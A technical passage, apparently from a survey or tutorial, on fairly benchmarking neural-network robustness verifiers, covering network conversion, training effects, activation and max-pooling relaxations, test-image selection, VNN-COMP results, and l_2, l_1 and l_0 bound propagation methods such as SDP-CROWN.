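Even with equal computing time, a tool with three options is easier to tune than one with fifty, and a tool's own developers will start from better guesses than anyone else. Inviting every tool's developers to review its settings before the test reduces these advantages, provided they all get the same tuning images.

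The tuning budget should apply to each norm separately. Settings that work well for l_inf may waste time or lose precision under l_2, because the hidden neurons have different bounds and therefore a different number of ReLUs are unstable. If a tool is tuned under l_inf and then run unchanged under l_2 and l_1, its l_2 and l_1 results are in effect those of an untuned tool.

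## Choosing the networks, activations and test inputs

A certified radius depends on the network's weights, activation functions and test images as well as on the verifier. Changing any of the first three can reverse a ranking of verifiers, so an experimenter should fix them all before running any tool.

### Giving every tool the same network

Every tool must use the same weights and input scaling, and its internal copy of the network must compute the same scores. Most tools import networks from ONNX, an open file format, and then rewrite them into a form they can handle. If the rewriting introduces an error, the tool certifies a different network.

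The radius is easy to scale wrongly because many networks expect pixel values between 0 and 1, while others expect values normalised by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) in pixel units becomes about 0.125 in normalised units. A tool that applies 0.031 to the normalised values tests a ball with a quarter of the intended radius and looks much stronger than it is. Dividing colour channels by different standard deviations also distorts the ball, turning an l_2 ball into an ellipsoid. Making the subtraction and division the network's first layer avoids both problems, because every tool then works in pixel units.

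Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using a mean μ and a variance v recorded during training, needs similar care. After a linear layer Wx + b, a converter can fold it into the weights:

W′ = γ·W/√(v + e), b′ = γ·(b − μ)/√(v + e) + β

Here γ and β are learned numbers, and e is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This step is exact. Folding batch normalisation into a convolution that comes after it can cause errors at the image border, because the convolution pads the border with zeros that don't include the shift.

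Some tools accept only fully connected layers, so a converter has to write each convolution as a dense matrix. A 3×3 filter on a 28×28 image has 9 weights. The corresponding 676×784 matrix has about 530,000 entries, only 6,084 of them nonzero. The function is unchanged, but a tool that stores every entry needs far more memory and time. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses networks that naturally consist of parallel paths. Its proposer stacked the paths into fully connected layers because many tools support only that layer type, as Ladner and colleagues explain.

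Running the original and converted networks on all test images and on random points in the balls around them, then comparing every score, catches most conversion errors. The random points are needed because the unchanged images alone may miss an error that appears only when a neuron switches state. VNN-COMP 2026 checked counterexamples with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX files, and did not penalise a counterexample that missed the output condition by at most 10⁻⁴. The same program and tolerance are a sensible starting point for checking conversions.

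Matching outputs are still not enough, because two networks can compute the same function but differ in how hard they are to verify. A VNN-COMP benchmark called Relusplitter exploits this by rewriting a network into an equivalent one in which formerly stable neurons are unstable.

The small network from the first section shows the effect. Its margin was ReLU(x1 + x2 + 3) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and the first neuron was always active in the balls considered. We can replace that neuron by

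3 + ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)

which has the same value throughout those balls. But both new neurons are unstable, and the parallel lines of Fast-Lin lose another ε on them. The proved lower bound under l_inf drops from 3 − 3ε to 3 − 4ε, and the certified radius from 1 to 0.75. The minimal adversarial distance is still 1.5. Every tool should therefore start from the same file, and the comparison should list any rewriting that a tool does afterwards.

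### How training decides the winner

Ordinary training reduces errors on unchanged images, and adversarial training reduces errors on images that an attack has altered. Certified and Lipschitz-controlled training instead make proofs easier, as the previous section described. The resulting networks may have the same architecture and similar accuracy, but they tend to suit different tools:

| Training | Typical effect | Tools it tends to favour |
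|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | small adversarial distances, loose bounds | complete tools, if the network is small |
| Adversarial | larger distances, bounds still loose | branch and bound, MIP, SDP |
| Certified | simple bounds close to the true values | fast bound propagation |
| Lipschitz-controlled | scores change slowly everywhere | Lipschitz methods, in the norm used for training |

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes two of these extremes, which the α,β-CROWN team encountered while preparing large residual networks for the competition. Pure certified training gave inaccurate networks that even interval bounds could verify easily, while pure adversarial training gave networks that nobody could verify. The team settled on a mixture in which certified training had a weight of 95 or 99 percent.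 On one of the resulting CIFAR-100 networks, plain CROWN proved 29 percent of the images robust at an l_inf radius of 1/255, and an attack failed on 40 percent, so stronger verifiers could differ only on the 11 percent of images that neither CROWN nor the attack had settled.

The same competition included a more controlled test. The team behind MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, trained one residual architecture twice, against a weaker attack (A) and a stronger one (B), and created 72 instances for each. α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 20 instances for A and 28 for B, MN-BaB on 18 and 27, and VeriNet, a third verifier, on 12 and 20. Stronger training of the same type therefore helped all three about equally. But all three combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Stronger training may well affect tools from different families less evenly, as Li and colleagues' results for complete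 and incomplete methods suggest.

Certified training no longer guarantees a network that is easy to verify, because recent methods such as MTL-IBP give up some ease of verification for accuracy. The VNN-COMP 2026 results on MTL-IBP networks varied widely between tools, as described below.

Lipschitz-controlled training ties networks to a particular verification method more strongly than other training does, because Lipschitz methods give useful radii only on networks trained this way. Testing these methods on only one kind of network therefore overrates or underrates them. The next section discusses a similar issue with the retrained networks in Chiu and colleagues' l_2 tests of SDP-CROWN.

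### What each activation does to the bounds

Bound propagation encloses every activation function between two lines, but where those lines are loose depends on the function. For ReLU, they leave a gap only at unstable neurons, and the gap is widest at the kink.

Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, so they are never exactly linear. For negative inputs the curve bends upwards, so the line joining its two ends lies above it and a tangent lies below. For positive inputs the tangent lies above and the joining line lies below. If the input range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it somewhere to the right of zero, or joins the two ends if that point would lie beyond the range. The lower line is built the same way from the right end, touching the curve to the left of zero.

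The table gives the vertical gap between two parallel enclosing lines for two input ranges.

| Activation | Input from −2 to 2 | Input from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Tanh | 0.40 | 0.09 |

A better method for choosing the lines that bound ReLU can only help with unstable neurons, and a better choice of tangent points for sigmoid doesn't improve the bounds on ReLU. A tool's lead on ReLU networks is therefore weak evidence that it will also lead on sigmoid networks.

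Max-pooling returns the largest of several inputs, often a 2×2 block of pixels, so its relaxation needs a plane over several variables instead of a line. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such relaxation in a tool called MaxLin. Suppose input k lies between l_k and u_k, input i has the largest upper limit and input j has the second largest.

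1. If l_i is at least u_j, input i always wins, and the output is exactly x_i.
2. Otherwise, the upper bound is u_j + (x_i − l_i)·(u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i).
3. The lower bound is whichever input has the highest midpoint between its limits.

For example, let x1 lie between 0 and 4 and x2 between 1 and 2. The upper bound is 2 + x1/2 and the lower bound is x1. The upper bound never exceeds 4, which is the true maximum.

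A verifier can also express pooling through ReLUs, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) chains such steps to handle a whole block, and the verifier nnenum used a similar conversion in 2022. The conversion is exact, but it leads to a different relaxation. In the example, the usual upper line for the ReLU gives the bound 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 + 1.2, which can reach 4.4. But at the point (0, 1) it gives 1.6 and MaxLin gives 2, while the true value is 1. Neither bound is tighter everywhere, so which one certifies more depends on the rest of the network.

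Support for max-pooling has also been uneven. Bai and colleagues list several methods whose papers explain how to handle max-pooling but report experiments only on networks without it. On their own max-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN's branch and bound needed more than 13 GB of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image, so they counted every image that triggered it as not verified. Their results therefore show how α,β-CROWN performs without branch and bound, its main strength. Support had improved by 2026, but only four of the thirteen competition tools proved anything on VGGNet16, a large image classifier with max-pooling, where α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances.

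### MaxLin as a controlled design

Most published studies compare one complete program with another, so a difference in radius could come from the relaxation, the search for the largest radius or the code. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by inserting their max-pooling bounds into existing verifiers. For each verifier, they changed only those bounds and kept the same networks, images, search routine and bounds for the other activations.

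MaxLin was compared in the CNN-Cert framework with CNN-Cert's own pooling bounds and with those of Ti-Lin, an earlier method. The comparison used 15 networks, three norms and 10 random test images per network. The table shows the average certified radii for two convolutional ReLU networks on MNIST.

| Network | Norm | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | MaxLin's gain over CNN-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
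| 4 layers | l_inf | 0.0132 | 0.0184 | 0.0208 | 58% |
| 4 layers | l_2 | 0.0443 | 0.0648 | 0.0713 | 61% |
| 4 layers | l_1 | 0.0854 | 0.1264 | 0.1381 | 62% |
| 5 layers | l_inf | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 | 111% |
| 5 layers | l_2 | 0.0516 | 0.0736 | 0.0999 | 93% |
| 5 layers | l_1 | 0.1015 | 0.1429 | 0.1900 | 87% |

MaxLin certified a larger average radius in all 45 combinations of network and norm. The gain over CNN-Cert ranged from 36 percent to the paper's headline figure of 111 percent. The gain was smallest under l_inf on the 4-layer network but largest under l_inf on the 5-layer network. Running times were mostly similar, as expected, since the tools share nearly all their code.

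Ti-Lin certified smaller radii than MaxLin, even though its pooling bounds enclose the smallest possible volume around the pooling function alone. MaxLin's upper bound is the tightest for a ReLU layer and the pooling layer together, provided the ReLU uses the standard upper line. A proof that a relaxation is the tightest for one layer is therefore weak evidence of the radius it will certify for a whole network.

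A second experiment compared MaxLin with 3DCertify in ERAN, a verification framework that handles only l_inf here. 3DCertify searches a set of candidate planes for the best upper bound. MaxLin certified larger average radii on 10 of 11 networks, by 40 percent on one and by 1 to 6 percent on the other nine. On the remaining network, LeNet (a small convolutional network) with sigmoid activations on MNIST, MaxLin's average radius was 1.4 percent smaller, but it ran about five times as fast, its largest speed advantage over 3DCertify.

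LeNet is useful because the experiments covered it with four activations. These are MaxLin's gains under l_inf:

| Activation in LeNet | Over CNN-Cert | Over Ti-Lin | Over 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 74% | 12% | 2.6% |
| Sigmoid | 52% | 26% | −1.4% |
| Tanh | 54% | 15% | 1.0% |
| Arctan | 56% | 15% | not supported |

The pooling bounds are the same in every row. Their advantage over CNN-Cert was largest with ReLU, and their advantage over Ti-Lin was largest with sigmoid. They did worse than 3DCertify only with sigmoid. The activation affects the results even for a method that doesn't change how it is bounded, because it determines the ranges that reach the pooling layer. The four networks also have different weights, so the table does not isolate the effect of the activation.

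Ten images are enough to support only some of these conclusions. Xiao and colleagues defend the number by citing an earlier finding that averages over 10 and 1,000 images were similar. If the difference between two tools varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the mean radius, the average difference over 10 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percent. A gain of 58 percent is far larger than this error, but a loss of 1.4 percent or a gain of 1.0 percent could be chance. With 100 images, the standard error falls to 0.5 percent.

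The two experiments also show why results from different frameworks shouldn't be combined in one table. On the 4-layer MNIST network, MaxLin's average l_inf radius was 0.0208 in CNN-Cert and 0.0113 in ERAN. The CNN-Cert test used random images and the ERAN test used the first ten, and the surrounding code also differed, so we can't tell from the averages alone which difference caused the gap.

### A workable spread of networks

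No single network can represent all of these cases, but a handful can cover the main ones:

- a small ReLU network with ordinary training, for which MIP can compute exact distances, so that every certified radius has a true value beside it;
- one convolutional ReLU architecture trained three times, with ordinary, adversarial and certified training, to show how much of a tool's lead depends on training;
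- a Lipschitz-controlled version of the same architecture, if the comparison includes a Lipschitz method or makes claims about l_2;
- a sigmoid or tanh version and a max-pooling version, for the tools that support them.

Keeping the architecture fixed separates the effect of training from the effect of network size. Depth and width are worth testing separately, as a later section discusses. Training each network with two or three random seeds is also worthwhile, because two runs of the same method can produce networks that differ in how hard they are to verify.

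A comparison should report results separately for each network. An average over all networks depends on how many of each type the experimenter included, and it hides changes in the verifiers' ranking from one network to another. The comparison should also list each network's accuracy on unchanged images beside its certified radii, because a network that always predicts the same class is useless but has an unlimited certified radius.

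### Drawing the test images

The simplest defensible method is to draw images at random from the test set, with a published seed, before running any tool. A hundred images is a reasonable number if the slowest tool can process that many. Every tool gets the same images, so the results can be compared image by image.

An image should count towards the average radius only if the reference version of the network classifies it correctly. Authors differ on this. If a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a tool certifies an average radius of 0.020 on those, counting the other 20 as zero lowers the average to 0.016.

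Comparing average certified radii requires no further selection of images, because each tool computes a radius for every correctly classified image. Tests at a fixed radius do require selection, because every tool proves all the images robust if the radius is tiny, and no tool proves any of them robust if it is large. Such instances use computing time without separating the tools.

OVAL21, a benchmark from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, solved this by giving each image its own radius. It contains three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with 10 images each. For every image, the proposers used one binary search to find the largest l_inf radius at which an attack fails, and another to find the smallest radius at which a simple relaxation fails to prove robustness. They chose a radius two thirds of the way from the smaller of these values to the larger. For example, if the relaxation fails from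 0.010 and the attack succeeds just above 0.025, the radius is 0.020.

This separated the 2022 tools well. α,β-CROWN proved 25 of the 30 instances, MN-BaB 19, VeriNet 17 and nnenum 3. But a tool that relies only on the simple relaxation will prove almost none, because most radii were deliberately chosen to be too large for it. The share of instances proved is therefore useful for comparing strong verifiers with one another, but it doesn't measure how robust the networks are.

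Radii chosen by attack can be too large, because the attack may miss closer adversarial examples. The MN-BaB team's two training benchmarks used 0.7 times the smallest radius at which their attack had succeeded, capped at 0.005. Competing tools still found adversarial examples for 12 of the 72 instances on one network and 11 on the other. In those cases, the first attack had either overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by at least 40 percent or found no example.

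Wrong proofs go unnoticed if every instance that an attack can break is removed. The vision transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 excludes such instances as far as possible. The tool ACT reported proofs for all of the benchmark's 200 instances, while the next best tool reported 123. With hardly any counterexamples left, the results cannot show whether the extra 77 proofs are correct. For this reason, the CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps about 18 percent of instances with known adversarial examples.

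### Measuring difficulty with a simple baseline

SuperSimple, the attack-and-CROWN baseline from the previous section, is a quick way to check whether a benchmark is too easy. The table compares its number of proofs in VNN-COMP 2026 with the highest number by any tool.

| Benchmark | Instances | Most proofs by any tool | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 121 | 120 |
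| CORA image classifiers | 180 | 25 | 21 |
| Distribution shift | 72 | 64 | 53 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 161 |
| Relusplitter | 120 | 96 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 0 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 | 0 |

The malware benchmark can no longer separate good verifiers by what they prove, though it may still separate them by runtime. On the CORA benchmark, most solved instances are counterexamples, and SuperSimple found 126 of the 127, so scores there mainly reflect the strength of a verifier's attack. SuperSimple scored zero on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet because the α,β-CROWN team had filtered out the images that plain CROWN could prove.

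Before a new comparison, the experimenter can run SuperSimple on a few tuning images. If SuperSimple proves nearly everything the best tool proves, a larger radius or a harder network will show the differences between the tools more clearly.

### When one tool's runtime selects the instances

Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, also proposed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, which selects instances by how long α,β-CROWN takes on each. He trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, four on CIFAR-10 and two on Tiny ImageNet, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. The timeout rate ranged from 1.3 percent for a network trained at radius 8/255 to 14.3 percent for a wide network trained at 2/255.

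He then sorted the tasks by runtime. From each network he drew two tasks that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. These 60 instances cover a wide range of difficulty and take a small fraction of the computing time needed for all the tasks. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

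This sampling is useful, but it treats α,β-CROWN differently from its rivals. α,β-CROWN's timeouts make up 5 percent of all tasks but 30 percent of the sample. Suppose a rival also solves 95 percent of all tasks, and its failures are independent of α,β-CROWN's. With the original time limit and settings, α,β-CROWN would solve 70 percent of the sample and the rival about 95 percent, although the two are equally good. If the experimenter instead kept only tasks that α,β-CROWN had solved, the bias would favor α,β-CROWN, which would solve 100 percent of them while the rival would still solve about 95 percent.

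In practice, tasks that are hard for one branch-and-bound tool tend to be hard for the others, so the real bias is probably much smaller than in this example. α,β-CROWN's lead is more convincing because it came first even though the sample contained many of its own failures. Comparing runtimes on these instances requires more caution, because some tasks were selected for being slow on α,β-CROWN and none were selected that way for the other tools.

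Two changes would reduce the problem. The experimenter can sort tasks by the median runtime of several tools from different families, so that which tasks count as hard doesn't depend on a single tool. The experimenter can also weight the results by the known size of each runtime group to get an estimate for all test images. In the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, for instance, the timeout group should count for 14.3 percent of the estimate, not 30. The estimate will be rough because there are only three tasks in that group.

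Runtime also combines different kinds of difficulty. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, construct instances with answers known in advance and give each a "Difficulty Profile" that measures separate sources of difficulty. They tested five verifiers and found that different instances strained different parts of the verification process. One instance may be slow because the relaxation is loose and another because the search splits the wrong neurons. A sample that mixes both kinds gives a fairer ranking than one dominated by instances that expose a single tool's weakness.

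## How each norm is handled and which radii to test

A bound-propagation tool uses the norm in two places but handles it exactly only at the input. There, the dual norm gives the exact minimum of a linear function over the l_p ball, as in the first section. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the same step.

For each hidden neuron, the tool draws the enclosing lines using only that neuron's range. The lines must therefore hold for every combination of values within the neurons' ranges, and these combinations form a box.

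A box suits an l_inf ball, in which every pixel can change by the full radius at once. In an l_2 or l_1 ball, if one pixel changes by the full radius, no other pixel can change. A tool that uses a box still allows every pixel to change by the full radius, so its lines also cover combinations that no permitted input can produce. Chiu and colleagues quantify this gap for l_2, where the corners of a box with n coordinates lie √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For l_1, they lie n times as far, measured in l_1 distance.

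Once a weight matrix has mixed the pixels, the box is only an enclosure under l_inf too. But l_inf starts without the extra loss.

### Two neurons in three norms

A margin adapted from an example by Chiu and colleagues shows the effect in isolation:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)

The original input is (0, 0), where the margin is 1. The calculation for a ball of radius ε follows the same steps as before.

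1. Find the ranges. In all three norms a single coordinate can move by the full radius, so x1 and x2 each lie between −ε and ε.
2. Draw the lines. Both ReLUs enter with a minus sign, so only the upper line matters, which is x/2 + ε/2. The margin is therefore at least 1 − ε − x1/2 − x2/2.
3. Apply the dual norm. The weights (−1/2, −1/2) have l_1 norm 1, l_2 norm 0.707 and l_inf norm 0.5. Multiplied by ε, these are the most that the linear part can subtract under l_inf, l_2 and l_1.

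The adversary reaches the true minimum by raising both coordinates. Under l_inf each can rise by ε, which lowers the value by 2ε. Under l_2 each can rise by ε/√2, which lowers it by 1.414ε. Under l_1 the two rises add up to at most ε.

| Norm | Proved lower bound | Certified radius | True minimum | Minimal adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 |
| l_2 | 1 − 1.707ε | 0.586 | 1 − 1.414ε | 0.707 |
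| l_1 | 1 − 1.5ε | 0.667 | 1 − ε | 1 |

The certified radius is exact under l_inf, 17 percent too small under l_2 and a third too small under l_1. The method does worst under l_1, even though its certified radius is largest there.

The slopes of the lines are correct, and the error is entirely in the constant. Since ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, the constant must be at least the maximum of (|x1| + |x2|)/2. That maximum is ε over the l_inf box, 0.707ε over the l_2 ball and ε/2 over the l_1 ball. Substituting the l_2 and l_1 values into step 2 gives the true minima, 1 − 1.414ε for l_2 and 1 − ε for l_1.

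This loss could not occur in the small network in the first section, because only one of its neurons was unstable and the box was therefore just an interval.

### How the gap grows with the number of neurons

With n neurons instead of two, the margin is 1 minus the sum of n ReLUs. The constant becomes nε/2 over the box, √n·ε/2 over the l_2 ball and ε/2 over the l_1 ball. The box therefore inflates it by a factor of √n under l_2 and n under l_1. The radii follow from the same steps:

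| Norm | Certified radius | True distance | Certified, n = 100 | True, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 1/n | 1/n | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| l_2 | 2/(n + √n) | 1/√n | 0.0182 | 0.100 |
| l_1 | 2/(n + 1) | 1 | 0.0198 | 1.00 |

The true distances differ by a factor of 100, but the certified radii differ by a factor of two. Someone who saw only the certified radii would conclude that the norm hardly matters for this network. The radius shrinks by a factor of 5.5 under l_2 and 50.5 under l_1, about half the factor by which the constant grows, because the dual-norm step is still exact.

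This example was chosen to be bad. For a single ReLU layer and an l_2 ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues prove that ordinary bound propagation subtracts the radius times the l_1 norm of the negative slopes, when the l_2 norm would do. The l_1 norm is √n times the l_2 norm if all the slopes are equally large, and the two norms are the same if only one slope is nonzero. So √n is the most that a better method can gain on the constant. (A later passage of their paper has "at least a factor of √n", which reverses the theorem.)

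### How SDP-CROWN fits the lines to the ball

SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes that α-CROWN chooses and recomputes the constant for the ball. Let z be the inputs of one ReLU layer, lying in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ. Let c be the weights with which the later layers use the neurons, and g the slopes. Then c·ReLU(z) is at least g·z + h throughout the ball, where

h = −½ · [ λ·(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ ]

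φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λ·ẑ_i, g_i + λ·ẑ_i, 0)

The norms here are l_2 norms. Any positive λ gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for the best λ by gradient ascent. In the two-neuron example, ẑ is zero, c is (−1, −1) and g is (−½, −½), so ‖φ‖² is ½. The best λ is 0.707/ε, which gives h = −0.707ε, the exact constant found above.

Chiu and colleagues derive the formula by taking the dual of a semidefinite relaxation of the problem over the ball and solving by hand for everything except λ. An ordinary semidefinite method needs about n² variables for a layer of n neurons, while SDP-CROWN adds one. In their worked example, a small three-layer network, ordinary propagation proves that the output is at least −2, and SDP-CROWN proves that it is at least −1.41. The output simplifies to −|x1 − x2| in that ball, so −1.41 is the true minimum.

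The method weakens in larger networks partly because its formula is guaranteed to be the best possible only for a ball centred at zero, which hidden layers rarely have. For example, suppose a single neuron's input lies between 2 and 4, and c and g are both −1. The neuron is always active, so ordinary propagation loses nothing on it, but the formula loses 0.083 even with the best λ. Chiu and colleagues have an extended version that also uses the neuron ranges.

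Second, the tool needs a separate ball for each hidden layer. It calculates the radius by multiplying the input radius by the spectral norms of all the weight matrices up to that layer. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the resulting radius is safe. But if four matrices each have spectral norm 3, the radius after the fourth is 81 times the input radius, and the lines fitted to that ball may be of little use.

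### What SDP-CROWN verified under l_2

Chiu and colleagues tested nine networks on the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, using one Tesla V100 graphics processor. They gave α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN 300 optimisation steps each, and the branch-and-bound tools 300 seconds. The attack ceiling is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that projected gradient descent fails to break. This attack takes repeated small steps towards a wrong class and moves back into the ball whenever it leaves. "Lipschitz product" is a simple verifier that multiplies the spectral norms of all layers and compares the result with the margin. All accuracies are percentages.

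| Network | l_2 radius | Attack ceiling | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54 | 1.5 | 36 | 41 | 29 | 32.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.3 | 84.5 | 0 | 16 | 19.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 20 | 39 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 49.5 |
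| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 24/255 | 47 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 24/255 | 52.5 | 6 | 17.5 | 18 | 33 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 24/255 | 50.5 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 31 | 39.5 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 47.5 | 63.5 |

The last row is the paper's main example, a network with about 65,000 neurons. α-CROWN verifies 2.5 percent of the images, and β-CROWN verifies 5 percent but takes 289 seconds per image. The Lipschitz product, which is a product of spectral norms, reaches 47.5 percent with almost no computation. SDP-CROWN reaches 63.5 percent in 73 seconds per image. The Lipschitz product beats α-CROWN and β-CROWN on all eight convolutional networks, even though these two tools dominate l_inf competitions with the same bound-propagation approach.

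GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN with cutting planes, extra linear constraints that remove part of the relaxation without excluding any of the network's true behaviour. It finds them with a mixed-integer solver. Chiu and colleagues added the l_2 constraint to the solver's problem so that the cuts would be based on the ball rather than the box. Without this step, the baseline would have been weaker. BICCOS, which also uses cutting planes, came within three points of GCP-CROWN everywhere.

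The fully connected MNIST network is an exception. GCP-CROWN verifies 41 percent of images there, β-CROWN 36 percent and SDP-CROWN 32.5 percent. The network has only 994 neurons, so splitting cases helps, and the radius is more than three times that of the other MNIST tests. However, GCP-CROWN took 173 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN.

A full semidefinite method did much better on the same network, verifying 53 percent in about 0.3 hours per image. Chiu and Zhang (2023) introduced the method in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*. In their own main l_2 example, on an adversarially trained network, linear programming verified 20.9 percent of images, α,β-CROWN 67.2 percent and the semidefinite method 76.2 percent, close to the upper bound of 77.4 percent set by attacks. So semidefinite constraints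 can be tight under l_2 without Lipschitz training, but the method was too slow for the other eight networks in the table.

### What the retraining did for the results

Chiu and colleagues first trained each of the nine networks normally, then trained a new copy to imitate its outputs while keeping the spectral norms small. They state openly that they did this to keep the l_2 guarantees from being empty. But such training favours Lipschitz methods, as the previous section explained, and SDP-CROWN also needs small spectral norms for its hidden balls. The retraining also lowered accuracy. The three MNIST networks classify only 79 to 89.5 percent of unchanged images correctly, which is poor for MNIST.

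In November 2026, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues showed how much the retraining mattered by adding five networks trained without any control of the Lipschitz constant (*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*). "Affine-image" in the table is their new method, and the last column combines it with branch and bound. The time limit was 150 seconds.

| Network | l_2 radius | Attack ceiling | Lipschitz product | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | With branch and bound |
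|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary | 0.15 | 98 | 0 | 3 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5 | 0 | 5 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 |

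The Lipschitz product goes from beating every bound-propagation baseline on the convolutional networks to proving nothing. SDP-CROWN still beats α-CROWN everywhere, but it does worse than β-CROWN on CNN-A-Adv, so an l_2 ranking from the retrained networks would have been wrong for CNN-A-Adv.

The new affine-image method accounts for how a weight matrix reshapes a ball. Suppose two neurons compute z1 = x1 + 0.1·x2 and z2 = x1 − 0.1·x2 over an l_2 ball of radius 1. The possible pairs (z1, z2) form a thin, tilted ellipse, and the difference z1 − z2 never exceeds 0.2. SDP-CROWN encloses the ellipse in a disc of radius 1.41, in which the difference can reach 2. The affine-image method represents the ellipse as the matrix applied to the ball, which preserves the relationship between the two neurons. It also chooses the slopes freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN. Enforcing the new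 constraint exactly would again need a large semidefinite program, so the tool checks a simpler sufficient condition.

On the nine retrained networks, the new method gains only 2 to 11.5 points over SDP-CROWN because their hidden balls were already nearly tight. The largest gain is on the fully connected MNIST network, from 32.5 to 44 percent, or to 49.5 percent with branch and bound. Both results exceed GCP-CROWN's earlier 41 percent. The 2026 comparison omits GCP-CROWN on the grounds that it cannot generate proper cuts for l_2.

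The two papers report inconsistent results for the fully connected network. In 2025 the full semidefinite method verified 53 percent of images, but in 2026 the upper bound from the attack was 50.5 percent at the same radius. If both papers used the same 200 images, at least five of the certificates would have to be false. SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN and the Lipschitz product have identical scores in both papers, which suggests that neither the weights nor the images changed. Possible causes include numerical error in the semidefinite solver and a difference in how the two attacks treated the pixel limits. It would be worth rerunning the attack before reusing the 53 percent figure.

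### l_1 balls and changes to a few pixels

Of the tools listed earlier, α,β-CROWN and CNN-Cert accept l_1. Ordinary bound propagation handles l_1 just by applying its dual norm, l_inf, at the input. The lines that bound each activation are still computed from a box, which can loosen the bounds most for l_1.

The affine-image paper extends its formula to every norm from l_1 to l_inf, but all its experiments use l_2. The extension is weak for l_1 because Chiu and colleagues derive the same constant as for the l_2 ball of equal radius, which contains the l_1 ball. In the two-neuron example, this would give a constant of 0.707ε and a certified radius of 0.83, which is better than the 0.667 from ordinary propagation but still below the true distance of 1.

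Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, name two dedicated l_1 verifiers from 2021, one by Behl and colleagues and one by Wu and Zhang. They study the l_0 ball, which limits how many pixels change but not by how much. This set is not convex, because the midpoint between one-pixel changes to two different pixels is a two-pixel change. But bound propagation only minimises linear functions, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it.

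Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the convex hull of an l_0 ball is the intersection of the box of permitted pixel values and a stretched l_1 ball. In the stretched ball, each pixel's change is divided by the largest change possible for that pixel in that direction, and the resulting fractions sum to at most t, the number of pixels that may change.

Their example has three inputs with values −0.3, 0 and 0.65, each allowed to range from −1 to 1, and t = 2. A neuron computes 2·y1 − 3·y2 + 7·y3, which is 3.95 at the original input. Moving one input as far as it can go lowers the neuron by at most 1.4, 3 or 11.55 respectively. The three shapes then give three lower bounds:

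- The box lets all three inputs change, so it subtracts every contribution and arrives at −12.
- The stretched l_1 ball allows the whole budget to go into one input, so it subtracts the largest contribution twice and arrives at −19.15.
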